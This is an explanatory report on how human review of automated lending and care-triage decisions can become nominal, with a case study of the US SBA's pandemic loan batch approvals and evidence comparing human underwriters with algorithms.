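# Human review that exists on paper but is rarely used in automated lending and triage

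## What a manual exception path is and how it can stop working

A manual exception path moves a case from automated processing to a person who may decide it differently. Banks, insurers and public agencies that use software to decide applications usually have one, at least in their written procedures, because the designers of rules and statistical models can't foresee every case. The path can stop working even when the written procedure hasn't changed.

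### One loan application

A self-employed electrician applies online for a loan to replace his van. He, his lender and the scores below are fictional, but the steps are common.

The lender's software starts by checking the application for missing fields, comparing the applicant's name and address with identity records, and fetching a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories. The FDIC, the US deposit insurer and bank supervisor, tells its examiners in a manual on credit-card lending that a loan applicant's file typically holds the signed application, the borrower's verified identity and evidence of financial capacity (FDIC, 2007).

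A scoring model then awards points for facts about the applicant, such as past repayment, current debt and time in the present job, and adds them up. The modeller chose those facts because they separated good accounts from bad ones in a sample of earlier applicants. The sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, according to the manual's chapter on scoring (FDIC, 2024, online in its 2007 text). Facts outside the scorecard don't affect the total. The electrician broke his wrist last year and earned almost nothing for three months. His bureau report shows two late payments from that time but doesn't mention the injury.

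The lender then compares the score with a cut-off and lends only if the score is at or above it. Some banks put a band around the cut-off and have a person review every applicant whose score falls inside it. This lender's cut-off is 620 and its band runs from 590 to 650. The software approves applicants who score above the band and declines those who score below it, with no human action between application and outcome. This is called straight-through processing.

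The electrician scores 605. The software recommends a decline because he is below the cut-off, but it also sends his case to a loan officer because he is inside the band. This step is called a referral. The officer's screen shows the score, the recommendation, the factors that lowered his score the most, and the file. She reads his bank statements, sees that his income has recovered, asks him for the hospital letter, and approves the loan.

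Her decision is an override, a human decision that differs from the system's recommendation. It is a low-side override because it approves an applicant the score would reject. If he had scored 640 and she had turned him down because the statements showed an undeclared second loan, that would have been a high-side override, which rejects an applicant the score would accept.

She signs off by recording the outcome and her reason under her own name. Anyone who later looks up the case in the lender's database finds a name, a time and a result. They would find much the same if she had clicked "confirm decline" without opening the file. A sign-off recorded without real examination of the case is a nominal review. Much of the trouble in the cases that follow arises because nominal reviews are easily mistaken for real ones.

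Finally the lender sends the electrician a notice of the outcome. If the answer is no, he can appeal, meaning he can ask the lender to look again at a decision it has already made. An appeal and a referral may land on the same officer's desk, but the system starts a referral before there is a decision, and the applicant has to start an appeal after one. A lender cannot count on appeals to do the work of referrals, since many people who receive a wrong refusal will simply go elsewhere or give up. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws a similar line in draft guidance. Its example, in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is a bank that sets credit limits by algorithm and has a person look only when a customer challenges the result. The ICO classes that as a decision without meaningful human involvement. (ADM is automated decision-making,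 and the UK GDPR is the country's main data-protection law.)

### A request for nursing-home care

Triage means sorting people or claims by need, urgency or eligibility to decide who gets what, and when. The process resembles the lender's. Suppose a daughter asks a public agency for a nursing-home place for her father. An assessor visits and fills in a questionnaire on washing, dressing, memory, falls and the help he has at home. Software checks the answers for gaps, turns them into a need score, and compares it with thresholds for a nursing-home place, care at home, or no service. Most requests go straight to a result. A few go to a senior clinician, such as when the score is low but the man has been in hospital twice in a month. She reads the notes, can put him in a higher or lower category than the software recommends, and signs the decision. The family gets a letter and can appeal.

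The two examples differ mostly in which cases the software has to flag and how much harm a delay can do. A lender's band catches borderline scores, but the father's case may be unusual without being borderline. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the same point about welfare claims. It says a person should review claims that do not fit the preset criteria, such as those where income records conflict with what the claimant declared or where no document shows the claimant's hardship. Waiting a week for a loan sets the electrician back a week, but a frail man may fall while he waits for a review, so pressure to keep the queue moving is not always about saving money.

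### Why organisations keep the route

Manual review is slow and costs far more per case than software does, so it is fair to ask why anyone keeps it.

Law is one reason. UK data-protection law used to prohibit, with narrow exceptions, decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if no human had a real part in them. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) has permitted more of these decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists human intervention and a way to contest the decision among those safeguards. Real human involvement can also take a system out of this legal category. ICO's impact assessment for the draft guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that many organisations describe their systems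 as "decision support" for that reason. It is harder to establish what courts and regulators accept as real involvement.

Contracts and a bank's own policy can have the same effect. A firm that buys or insures loans can require a human underwriter to handle certain kinds of loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, tells examiners that lending policies generally allow exceptions through an established process. It also expects a policy to state who may grant exceptions and how staff justify, approve and report them.

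An organisation can also point to a manual route to reassure the public. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. In another survey, of businesses that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These answers are self-reported, and not all of the AI these businesses use makes decisions about people. The figures also don't measure how often a check changes the result.

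The route has to work to serve any of these purposes except the last, which only requires, at least for a while, that people believe it works.

### Five conditions

A review path works only if all five of the following hold. The failures are invented.

1. The right cases reach a person. A system may detect that it is very uncertain and carry on regardless, the EDPS warns, if nobody has built in a mechanism for handing the case over. *Example of failure:* a lender refers only applications with missing documents, so the electrician, whose papers are complete, gets an automatic refusal.
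2. The person can see the file. That means the evidence as well as the score, and enough training to make sense of both. *Example of failure:* a clinician's screen shows the father's need score and a "confirm" button, while his hospital letters sit in another department's system that she cannot open.
3. There is time to read it. A self-assessment list for EU institutions, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), includes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work. *Example of failure:* a lender gives one officer 200 referrals a day, each with a file that takes ten minutes to read, which comes to more than 33 hours of reading.
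4. The person has authority to change the outcome. The authority must also work in the software, since a right to override is worth little if the system ignores the entry. *Example of failure:* an officer can select "approve", but an overnight program resets every case below the cut-off to "decline".
5. Using that authority carries no penalty. Operators can act on their own judgment only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding, in the view of the EDPS, which also notes that some hold back in case the system later turns out to have been right. *Example of failure:* a care agency counts every upgrade to a nursing-home place against the reviewer's annual appraisal and never counts a mistaken refusal.

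Some methods for the first condition are more exact than a band of scores. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one, conformal prediction, in which the model outputs a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people and system together were more accurate when the person could pick only from the set. The method still depends on new cases resembling those used to set it up, and for a man with a broken wrist and an otherwise ordinary file, the model might well output a set containing only a wrong answer.

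Sterz and colleagues give an overlapping but more philosophical list. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds to the fourth condition above. Sterz and colleagues explicitly exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, as when a stop button does not work or a workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default. To have adequate knowledge, a reviewer needs both the file and the time to read it. A tired or distracted reviewer lacks self-control in their sense.

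The five conditions cover penalties but not reviewers' intentions, largely for practical reasons. An outsider can read an appraisal scheme or a productivity target but can rarely tell what a reviewer intends. The list will therefore miss a reviewer who has every means to examine cases but doesn't care to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

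### Removed, never workable, or out of use

People tend to use the phrase "the human has been taken out of the loop" for three different situations in which reviewers no longer change outcomes.

Sometimes an organisation or legislature formally decides to remove the manual exception path. A dated statute, board minute or revised procedure records the decision, and the written rule then matches daily practice. People who disagree with the decision know whom to challenge.

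Sometimes the path never worked. The procedure included human review from the first day, but at least one condition it needed was always missing, perhaps because the reviewers' screen had no way to open the file. Records from such a system contain no earlier period in which people examined cases and changed results.

Sometimes the path worked and then fell out of use. Reviewers once read files and overturned recommendations, then stopped, though nobody changed the procedure. This is drift, a gradual move away from written procedure without a decision to change it. The OCC, a US bank supervisor, tells examiners that when a bank's practice departs significantly from its policies, the lending culture may no longer be what the board wants, or managers may not be keeping front-line staff informed about policy changes.

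Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a lender's managers approve a software upgrade, and the new version lacks the override button. It seems right to count the path as removed by decision only if the people who approved the upgrade knew it would end the override and had the authority to end it. Otherwise the upgrade caused the failure, but nobody approved the removal. The remedy also depends on how the path failed. A path that never worked has to be built, while restoring one that fell out of use requires finding out what changed, because more training will not help if the change was in the workload.

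### Why a low override rate does not settle it

The obvious figure to check is the override rate, the share of human-reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation. A rate close to zero might suggest that the review is a sham.

A low override rate may be a sign that the exception path has stopped working, but a good model also produces few overrides, and supervisors want few. If a scoring system predicts losses well and reflects the risks management wants to take, the FDIC expects the bank to use overrides "with considerable caution". In its view, a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off and makes it hard to tell whether the model works. The EDPS, which focuses on the person affected, says that a system needing frequent human intervention to work properly has design faults and should not go into production until its owners have dealt with them. The OCC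 discusses exceptions to lending policy, which are related to score overrides but not identical. It says that many exceptions can mean that the bank is taking too much risk or that its policy is too strict, while having none can mean that the policy is too loose or vague for anything to count as an exception.

A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Call the share of reviewed cases in which the recommendation is wrong *e*, and the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers correct (the catch rate) *c*. If reviewers never spoil a correct recommendation, then

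override rate = *e* × *c*

Judging human review requires the catch rate, *c*, but the override rate gives only the product of *c* and the software's error rate. For example, officers at two lenders might review 1,000 cases per lender. At the first, the software is wrong in 20 cases and the officers correct 18. At the second, it is wrong in 180 and the officers also correct 18. Both lenders report an override rate of 1.8%, but the catch rate is 90% at the first and 10% at the second, where officers signed off on wrong decisions for 162 people.

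The override rate also doesn't distinguish between the three situations. It can be near zero whether a path never worked or fell out of use. If an organisation has formally removed its path, there are no reviewed cases to divide by, but the rate is zero if the organisation reports overrides as a share of all decisions.

Tracking the override rate over time is of limited help in detecting whether officers have stopped reviewing files. The FDIC accepts that overrides may rise for a while when a bank moves to a new scoring system, until staff are reasonably confident in it. In a healthy introduction, the rate therefore starts high and then falls. It would also do so if officers read the files at first but stopped as referrals piled up.

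## US pandemic disaster loans: approvals in batches that reviewers could not open

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) makes Economic Injury Disaster Loans (EIDL) to small firms that lose income after a disaster, usually a local one such as a hurricane. Before 2020, the agency received about 65,000 applications a year. In March 2020 it declared every state a disaster area because of COVID-19. By 10 April it had more than 4.5 million applications, nearly 70 years' worth at the old rate.

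The SBA kept a human approval at the end of the process, and two investigations later looked at what that approval involved. The SBA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published *Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* in October 2020. *Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022), by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, added internal emails and guidance.

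### From two employees to one

Before the pandemic, SBA had a "Rule of Two" that required at least two of its employees to approve each loan. Its computer systems were built for far fewer applications. The application portal failed several times in March 2020, once for more than six hours, and an upgrade may have let applicants see one another's data. Through an existing contractor, SBA brought in Rapid Financial Services, a firm that assesses business loans on an automated platform. Rapid's new system began receiving applications on 29 March and processing them on 6 April.

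The software took less than a second per application. It compared the applicant's details with commercial databases of identities, devices, phone numbers, email addresses and bank accounts, and raised an alert when something did not match. It then recommended that SBA approve the application, decline it or review it manually. An application with alerts generally went to a loan officer, who was supposed to examine them and pass the file to a team lead for the final decision. An application without alerts went directly to a team lead with a recommendation to approve.

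Only one employee, the team lead, remained on that direct route. An SBA official told the inspector general that the agency counted the software as the first review and the team lead as the second. The inspector general rejected this because the software could verify a bank account only about 60% of the time and the agency ignored some of the problems the software detected. SBA's managers replied that an automated check followed by a manual one was at least as strong as two manual ones. They also thought it odd to suppose that people reading files one at a time would spot patterns an algorithm would miss.

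The managers had a point, since a loan officer with one file open can't see that 60 others came from the same computer. But their argument holds only if the automated check works and the second reviewer actually reviews the applications. In August 2020, SBA discovered that the software had not consistently linked applications that shared the same details. Applicants could also change their bank account after the software had checked it, and until mid-August nothing triggered a second check.

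### The batch function

Rapid's first plan had SBA staff reviewing applications in detail, one at a time. The agency asked for a way to approve many at once. The Select Subcommittee obtained an email about this request that Rapid's chief technology officer sent to SBA on 30 March 2020, a week before processing began. SBA wanted to be able to approve as many as 500 applications together, although in use the batches held 25 to 50. The team lead's approval would be the "only inherently governmental check" before the agency committed the money. (In US contracting, an inherently governmental task is one that officials may not hand to a private firm.)

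The director of the SBA's processing centre told the subcommittee's staff that the system did not let team leads open the individual files in a batch. The inspector general had earlier reported that team leads approved batches with little or no vetting. If the director was right, the software made the review nominal, however careful the team lead was. Even if team leads could have opened the files, a batch of 50 would have taken four to five hours at the five to six minutes per file that their hourly goal allowed. A later section describes how doctors at an American health insurer also signed off claim denials in batches.

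The number of loans approved this way is uncertain. The Select Subcommittee put it at as many as 1.6 million of the 3.9 million applications that SBA eventually approved, or about 41%. Its staff inferred this from Rapid's counts in June 2021. About 2.2 million approvals had followed a recommendation for manual review, and the software had recommended roughly another 1.6 million applications directly to team leads. Together these equal the 3.8 million loans that SBA had approved by then, so team leads must have approved nearly everything that reached them directly. The 1.6 million is best read as an upper limit, because the count runs until ten months after SBA cut back on batches, and team leads may have opened some of the later files one by one.

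SBA approved fewer than half of the applications that the software sent for manual review. This lower approval rate does not show how many bad loans a reader would have caught in the batches, because the software had picked the batched applications for having fewer problems. Team leads had no way to catch bad loans from the file, so their catch rate on batched loans was effectively zero.

The batches also included applications with fraud alerts. SBA's instructions let Rapid include applications with up to two fraud indicators if the agency considered them minor, such as an email address that failed validation, a phone number not connected to the business, a location abroad, or a business whose registration the software could not confirm. One SBA official recalled that flagged applications were kept out of the batches, but the written instructions, the inspector general's findings and the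 contractor's account all contradict that.

SBA staff defended the policy by saying that these indicators ranked low in their hierarchy. But on 10 August 2020 the agency told loan officers to automatically decline any application that the software had flagged for an international client, or for an email address or phone number in somebody else's name. An applicant with a foreign location could therefore have been approved in a batch in April but declined automatically in August.

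### The files that a person did open

The other applications went to loan officers who could read them and see the alerts, but SBA had already decided what the officers should do about some of the most serious alerts.

The agency's reference guide of 15 May 2020 listed "Approve" as the action when an applicant had failed online identity verification, an owner's details were inconsistent, or a database listed the owner as dead. The officer did not have to phone anyone or ask for a document. A revised guide in June required a government identity document in such cases. By then SBA had approved more than 1.3 million applications, with and without identity alerts, for over $90 billion. SBA staff told the Select Subcommittee that identity theft was a particularly significant source of fraud in the programme.

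Officers who followed the May guide cleared the software's alerts without using their own judgment. An auditor who counted how often staff cleared alerts might have found a high rate and mistaken it for independent judgment. A high rate of disagreement with the software can therefore be as misleading as a low one.

*A Disaster*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gives an insider's view from September 2020. An unnamed SBA source said that loan staff routinely overrode fraud alerts, partly because of poor training and inadequate guidance. The training does seem to have been poor. A contract reviewer told the subcommittee that many recruits had little or no experience with loan applications and that hours-long training sessions rarely, if ever, mentioned fraud. For failed identity checks, however, better training in the May guide would only have led staff to approve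 applications more consistently.

SBA also set production goals of four decisions an hour for loan officers and ten to twelve for team leads. This gave a loan officer an average of 15 minutes to read a file and resolve any problems, including any call to the applicant. The inspector general concluded that the goals produced cursory reviews. The contract reviewer, who called them "quotas", described pressure to meet them at the expense of detecting fraud. Refusals counted towards the goals just as approvals did, so the goals did not directly reward approving, but an officer who spent an hour checking whether an applicant was real would fall behind.

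In one case described by the inspector general, an applicant submitted 38 applications, and the software flagged them as possible fraud or duplicates. Different loan officers handled some of them. SBA approved at least two, and the people who received the software's warnings did not stop the payments, which totaled $384,600.

### The agency's account of who decided

On 23 July 2020, Jovita Carranza, then the head of SBA, answered an early warning from the inspector general. In a letter that POGO quotes, she wrote that "All Loan decisions are ultimately made by people" and identified those people as loan officers who reviewed the system's recommendations.

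The first half of this was true of the batches only in that an employee had to approve them. The second half was wrong, because batches skipped the loan officers and went straight to team leads who could not open the files. Carranza may not have known how the function worked. SBA curtailed it 18 days after her letter.

In its formal reply to the inspector general that October, SBA still named the Rule of Two among the controls that governed loan approval. It also listed the improvements it had made to the system since March, with an asterisk to mark those that strengthened validation and controls. One of the marked entries, dated 24 April, is "Additional Permissions for Batch Approval".

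### Could the staff have read every file?

A rough estimate of the workload helps in judging whether SBA had a choice. The agency expanded its staff for this work more than fivefold, to over 8,000, which implies that it started with about 1,600. At the official goal of 15 minutes a file, the 4.5 million applications received by 10 April would take 1.125 million hours to read. A team lead's check of five to six minutes per file would add 375,000 to 450,000 hours.

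| Staff | One reading by a loan officer | Loan officer and team lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 88 working days | 117 to 123 working days |
| 8,000 | 18 working days | 23 to 25 working days |

This is only an illustration. The headcounts include support staff who did not decide loans, and the new recruits took months to arrive. Applications also kept coming, passing 14 million by 31 July. On the busiest day, 31 March, more than 680,000 came in, enough to occupy 1,600 people for 13 days. However, some applicants were plainly ineligible, and their files would have needed much less than 15 minutes.

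With the original staff, restoring the Rule of Two would have made the last applicants in the first wave alone wait nearly six months, longer than many of their businesses could have lasted. The larger workforce could have read the same files twice in about five weeks. The inspector general counted everyone in SBA's disaster office and found that it had just over 8,000 employees and contractors by 26 June, but the agency kept approving loans in batches until 10 August. It still had a huge number of applications to process, but a staff shortage better explains why batch approvals began than why they lasted into August.

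Approving loans in batches did not make the programme fast for everyone. Loans that SBA had paid out by the end of July took an average of 49 days from application to payment. Part of the delay came from a lack of funds rather than from reviewing applications. SBA had committed all its disaster money by 16 April, and the law that provided more did not come until 24 April.

### What can be said for the agency

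A loan could save a restaurant only if it arrived before the restaurant closed. Even the Select Subcommittee accepted that the demand could justify automated fraud checks. It objected to approving applications that no employee had examined, especially those with fraud indicators.

Congress had pressed for speed and removed some of SBA's usual safeguards. The CARES Act, the main US relief law of March 2020, let applicants request a grant of up to $10,000, payable within three days, alongside the loan. It also stopped SBA from using its strongest ordinary check, obtaining applicants' tax records directly from the tax authority. In a later report, staff of the House Small Business Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Congress had put rapid payment too far ahead of the risk of fraud and that SBA lacked the experience and capacity to do what the law required. They wrote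 that the Act forced SBA to lend on credit scores alone, but the inspector general read it as letting the agency judge applicants' ability to repay in another way. Nothing in the sources links the locked batch files to a requirement in the Act.

SBA also said that its controls had helped to reject 5.1 million applications and keep almost $184 billion from ineligible applicants, and that the inspector general had exaggerated the fraud. It had some evidence for the second claim. The inspector general had listed the ten internet addresses behind the most approved loans as a warning sign, but SBA traced them and reported that they belonged to accountants, law firms, loan-application preparers, a bank branch and a religious or cultural centre in Brooklyn, all of which could have been helping legitimate borrowers. The inspector general answered that investigators had already seized more than $450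 million from over 15,000 fraudulent loans.

SBA and its inspector general never agreed on a total for fraud. In 2023 the inspector general estimated potential fraud at more than $200 billion across this programme and the Paycheck Protection Program, SBA's other large pandemic loan scheme. The House Small Business Committee attributes $136 billion of that to the disaster loans. SBA put likely fraud in both programmes at about $36 billion. These totals do not separate batched loans from those an officer read, so we cannot tell from them how much money was lost through the batches.

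### How far to trust a partisan source

Staff working for Democrats wrote the fullest account, which concerns the Trump administration, so its arguments need to be read with care. The staff found that nearly 95% of federal prosecutions for fraud in the programme involved applications from its first five months, and took this as a sign that weak early controls had caused much of the fraud. But SBA had already approved about 85% of its eventual loans by August 2020, and prosecutors had had longer to investigate the early ones.

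The account of the approval process is better supported. The inspector general had already reported the loss of the second reviewer, the batches of 25 to 50, the hourly goals and the ignored alerts. The Republican staff accepted all four points but cited the inspector general for them, so this shows agreement across party lines but is not separate confirmation. The locked files, the agency's request for the batch function and the figure of 1.6 million depend on the Select Subcommittee. For the locked files, it relied on an SBA official who ran the processing centre and had no obvious reason to make the agency look worse. For the request, it had the contractor's email. The figure of 1.6 million was inferred from the contractor's counts.

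### Emptied by instruction

This review became a formality more because of instructions than because staff gradually grew less careful. In the older disaster-loan programme, two employees had approved each loan. For the pandemic programme, SBA asked for batch approval before the new system had processed its first application, so team leads never had a habit of reading those files to lose. The orders to approve loans despite failed identity checks were in a written guide. Tired staff on the manual route, working to an hourly goal, may also have read less each week, but the evidence for that is weak compared with the documentary evidence for the instructions.

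SBA kept the Rule of Two in its list of controls instead of openly repealing it, and told its inspector general that people decided every loan. A borrower or member of Congress who read only those statements would have had no reason to ask about batches.

On 10 August 2020, the day the inspector general briefed Carranza on the latest findings, SBA curtailed batch approval by email. It also required staff to research and resolve every alert before deciding a loan, and to document their work. That same day, it began refusing some applications automatically, which took those decisions away from reviewers. SBA expected the refusals to include legitimate businesses, which then had to appeal and supply more documents. In early 2021 it began obtaining tax records again and checking applicants against a federal list of people and firms ineligible for payments. By April it was also instructing officers,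 in its guide, to phone applicants whose identity was in doubt.

*COVID-19 Relief* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that SBA staff manually reviewed all applications before approval after August 2020. But SBA had paid out more than $210 billion of an eventual $385 billion before its full process for detecting fraud was in place, so much of the checking had to happen after the money had gone. SBA sent its inspector general almost 3 million referrals for likely fraud in the programme. Officials in the inspector general's office told GAO that they could not act on about 2 million of them, because the files were duplicates, contained errors or held too little information to investigate.

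## Mortgages and consumer loans: who still gets a human underwriter, and what the human adds

The SBA dropped its second reader in an emergency, but mainstream lenders have been replacing underwriters, the staff who judge whether a borrower will repay, with software for decades. The results have often been good. What applicants lose depends on whether those the software can't approve still reach a person, and whether that person decides any better than the software would have.

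### When the mortgage scorecard returns "refer"

The US Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against losses on home loans. A lender enters the applicant's income, debts and credit history into underwriting software, which sends them to an FHA scorecard called TOTAL (Technology Open to Approved Lenders). The scorecard returns either "accept" or "refer". After an "accept", staff still check that payslips and bank statements match what the lender entered, but nobody has to judge the credit risk again. After a "refer", one of the lender's underwriters must judge the risk from the file, using separate FHA rules for manual underwriting that let the underwriter count strengths such as savings that remain after the purchase.

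Unlike the electrician's referral in the first section, an FHA referral leaves the decision to the underwriter without recommending refusal. Approving a referred loan is therefore not an override, so the override rate doesn't help us judge this route. It would be more useful to know how many referred applications an underwriter actually works through, and how many of those she approves.

In March 2019, FHA expanded manual underwriting to reduce the risk in its portfolio, requiring lenders to underwrite by hand applicants who had low credit scores and high debts relative to income, as Brooks reported in *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans* (2019). A week later, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019) reported that analysts thought many of the flagged loans would probably never get FHA's endorsement, its agreement to insure a loan.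 In other words, they expected many borrowers referred to a human to end up without a loan.

The analysts' forecast could come true in at least two ways. FHA insures loans that meet its rules but doesn't require lenders to make them, so a lender can turn away every referred applicant without opening the file. It might do so because manual work is expensive or because it fears blame if the loan goes bad. Or its underwriters might read each file carefully and conclude that the applicant can't afford the house.

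Public totals don't show how many applicants still get a human underwriter. HUD (2026) counted 876,498 newly insured loans in fiscal 2025, so each percentage point is nearly 8,800 loans. First-time buyers took out 83% of the loans for house purchases. But the count excludes applicants whom lenders turned away after a referral. *Denial Rates on Government-Insured Mortgages Steady in 2025* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that lenders refused 22.0% of FHA applications in 2025, but that figure combines refusals of every kind.

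Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, and the scorecard refers 220 of them. One lender refuses all 220 unread and approves everyone else. The other reads the 220 and approves 60, but also refuses 60 applicants the scorecard had accepted, because their documents turned out to be wrong. Both lenders have a denial rate of 22%. Such totals don't show what share of FHA loans people now underwrite by hand, how many lenders decline to offer manual underwriting, or why. Finding out would take records that track each referral to its outcome and show whether an underwriter opened the file.

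### How supervisors expect banks to handle overrides

In consumer lending, where scores usually come with a recommendation, bank supervisors have detailed expectations about overrides. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, sorts them by reason. An informational override is based on a fact that the score does not include, such as the electrician's hospital letter. A policy override follows a special rule management has set for a type of application. An intuitional override is based on the officer's own judgment. A bank that records the reason for each override can later check how often its officers added facts and how often they acted on hunches.

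Examiners look for written limits on lending outside the guidelines and for procedures to track these loans individually and in total. The bank marks each of these loans with a code so that it can compare their repayment with that of other loans. Examiners also check whether staff remove the codes in a way that spoils the comparison.

This comparison can show that officers were right to approve people below the cut-off, but not whether they were right to refuse people above it, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. If officers stop approving people below the cut-off, the bank also stops collecting the evidence that might have shown those approvals were worthwhile.

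The FDIC also defines its rates differently from the override rate in the first section, which counts only cases that a person reviewed. Its low-side rate is

low-side override rate = applicants below the cut-off who got credit ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

and the high-side rate divides refusals above the cut-off by all applicants above it. Take a bank with 4,000 applicants below the cut-off, 80 of whom get loans. Its low-side rate is 2%. If the bank had referred only 100 of the 4,000, its officers approved four out of five files they saw. If it had referred all 4,000, they approved one in 50, and may have been clicking through the rest. The FDIC's rate is the same either way, so an examiner also needs the number of referrals.

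The FDIC manual lists "extremely low or non-existent exception volumes" as a possible warning sign, alongside high or rising ones. Like the OCC, however, the FDIC suspects that low volumes come from a vague lending policy rather than from officers who have stopped using their judgment. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told banks to review how overrides performed, and it named excessive overrides among the bad practices examiners had found. *Retail Lending*, a later OCC handbook, tells examiners to watch approved exceptions and small changes in credit criteria for signs that a bank is moving towards riskier borrowers. Supervisors worry chiefly about bad loans, so they look hardest for too much discretion. The next section covers European law on credit scoring, which starts from the applicant's interests.

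The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, the best-known US guidance on managing the risks of relying on models, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring that day, in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

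The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices. It covers statistical models but not generative AI, AI agents or fixed rules without a statistical basis. A scorecard fitted to past loans would fall within it, but a rule that sends scores between 590 and 650 to an officer probably would not. The sections on developing, validating, monitoring and governing models do not discuss staff who override a credit score. They mention exceptions only to note that good documentation helps a bank track them. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) lists two earlier letters that the agency was withdrawing. The credit-card manual is not one of them, so its 2007 passages on overrides appear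 to stand.

### A randomised contest on car loans

If underwriters make worse decisions than software, an applicant may lose little when manual review is no longer available. The strongest evidence for that view comes from an experiment in US car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares applications randomly assigned to a human underwriter or an algorithm. Lenders normally send underwriters the difficult cases, so without random assignment the underwriters would look bad whatever their skill. The sample held 140,000 applications, according to the 2020 working paper by Jansen and colleagues.

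The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' and had a 6.8% lower default rate. If the 6.8% is a relative difference, a 10% default rate on the underwriters' loans would correspond to about 9.3% on the algorithm's. The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, which explains some of the extra profit and makes the lower default rate more impressive, since higher payments are harder to keep up.

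Underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complicated ones, underwriters fell behind, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly steady. This counts against the usual defence of manual review, that people should handle the hard cases. It also counts against FHA's 2019 rule, which sent borrowers with low credit scores and heavy debts to human underwriters.

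Jansen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to agency conflict, where an employee's interests differ from the employer's. An underwriter who gains from approving more loans might nudge a borrower over a threshold that the lender set for its own protection. The gap was larger at thresholds with more scope for such conflict. Indarte (2021), in discussion slides on *Rise of the Machines*, summarised this as people doing worse where they had most to gain from strategic manipulation, and raised questions about the mechanism and how far the results extend to other lenders. If incentives are to blame, a lender could change how it pays underwriters instead of replacing them.

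The experiment compared human underwriting with full automation, so it did not test automation with a manual exception path. A lender might do best with an algorithm for nearly everyone and an officer for cases like the man with the broken wrist, but this comparison would not show that. Measures of loan profit and default also leave out creditworthy people who never got a loan.

### How much of a manager's judgment can a model copy?

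Evidence on business loans suggests that much of what people add is predictable enough to automate. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines credit ratings in which a scorecard gave each borrower a preliminary grade and a bank manager assigned the final one. The managers departed substantially from the scorecard, but fairly simple machine-learning programs could reproduce their choices with more than 95% accuracy.

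That figure measures agreement with the managers, not whether they were right. It suggests that most of their adjustments followed patterns, such as correcting a scorecard that treated different industries too much alike. A bank could build such corrections into its next scorecard. Managers also gave some weight to the quality of the borrower's own management, and part of their discretion was idiosyncratic. A model that leaves out the idiosyncratic part might lose only noise, or it might miss a decisive fact about a borrower.

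The managers' discretion also shrank over time. Either the scorecard had improved, leaving less to correct, or banks had come to rely more on automatic ratings, and the paper leaves both explanations open. This is an example from real lending data of why a falling override rate is hard to interpret, as the first section described.

### LendingClub: reviewers who raised the price

*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, ICML 2026) came closer to testing a second look by a person. The study used loan applications from 2007 to 2020 to LendingClub, a large US online lending platform. LendingClub's algorithm set an interest rate, and the platform then picked some borrowers at random for verification even when nothing in their applications required it. Woo and colleagues treat this verification as human review of the algorithm's decision. They matched borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles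 and compared those who were verified with those who were not.

Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The human adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted, so reviewers seem to have noticed something the algorithm missed.

Alternatively, the higher rate itself may have caused the defaults by making the payments harder to afford. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding as an instrument, something that shifts interest rates for reasons unrelated to a particular borrower's risk. They estimated how much of the change in rates came from the shock, then checked whether that part predicted default. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly detected risk rather than created it. This holds only if the shock affected defaults through interest rates alone. If it also changed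 who applied or who got a loan, the estimate would include those effects too.

The random verification has a weakness too, because LendingClub also verified borrowers it had a reason to check. If the verified group includes them, some of its members were riskier from the start, and matching on recorded credit profiles would only partly correct for that. Reviewers may also have had information the algorithm lacked, such as a payslip, although Woo and colleagues believe both worked from the same information. The human would have added something either way, but a lender could copy a reviewer's skill in software, whereas it would still have to collect the payslip.

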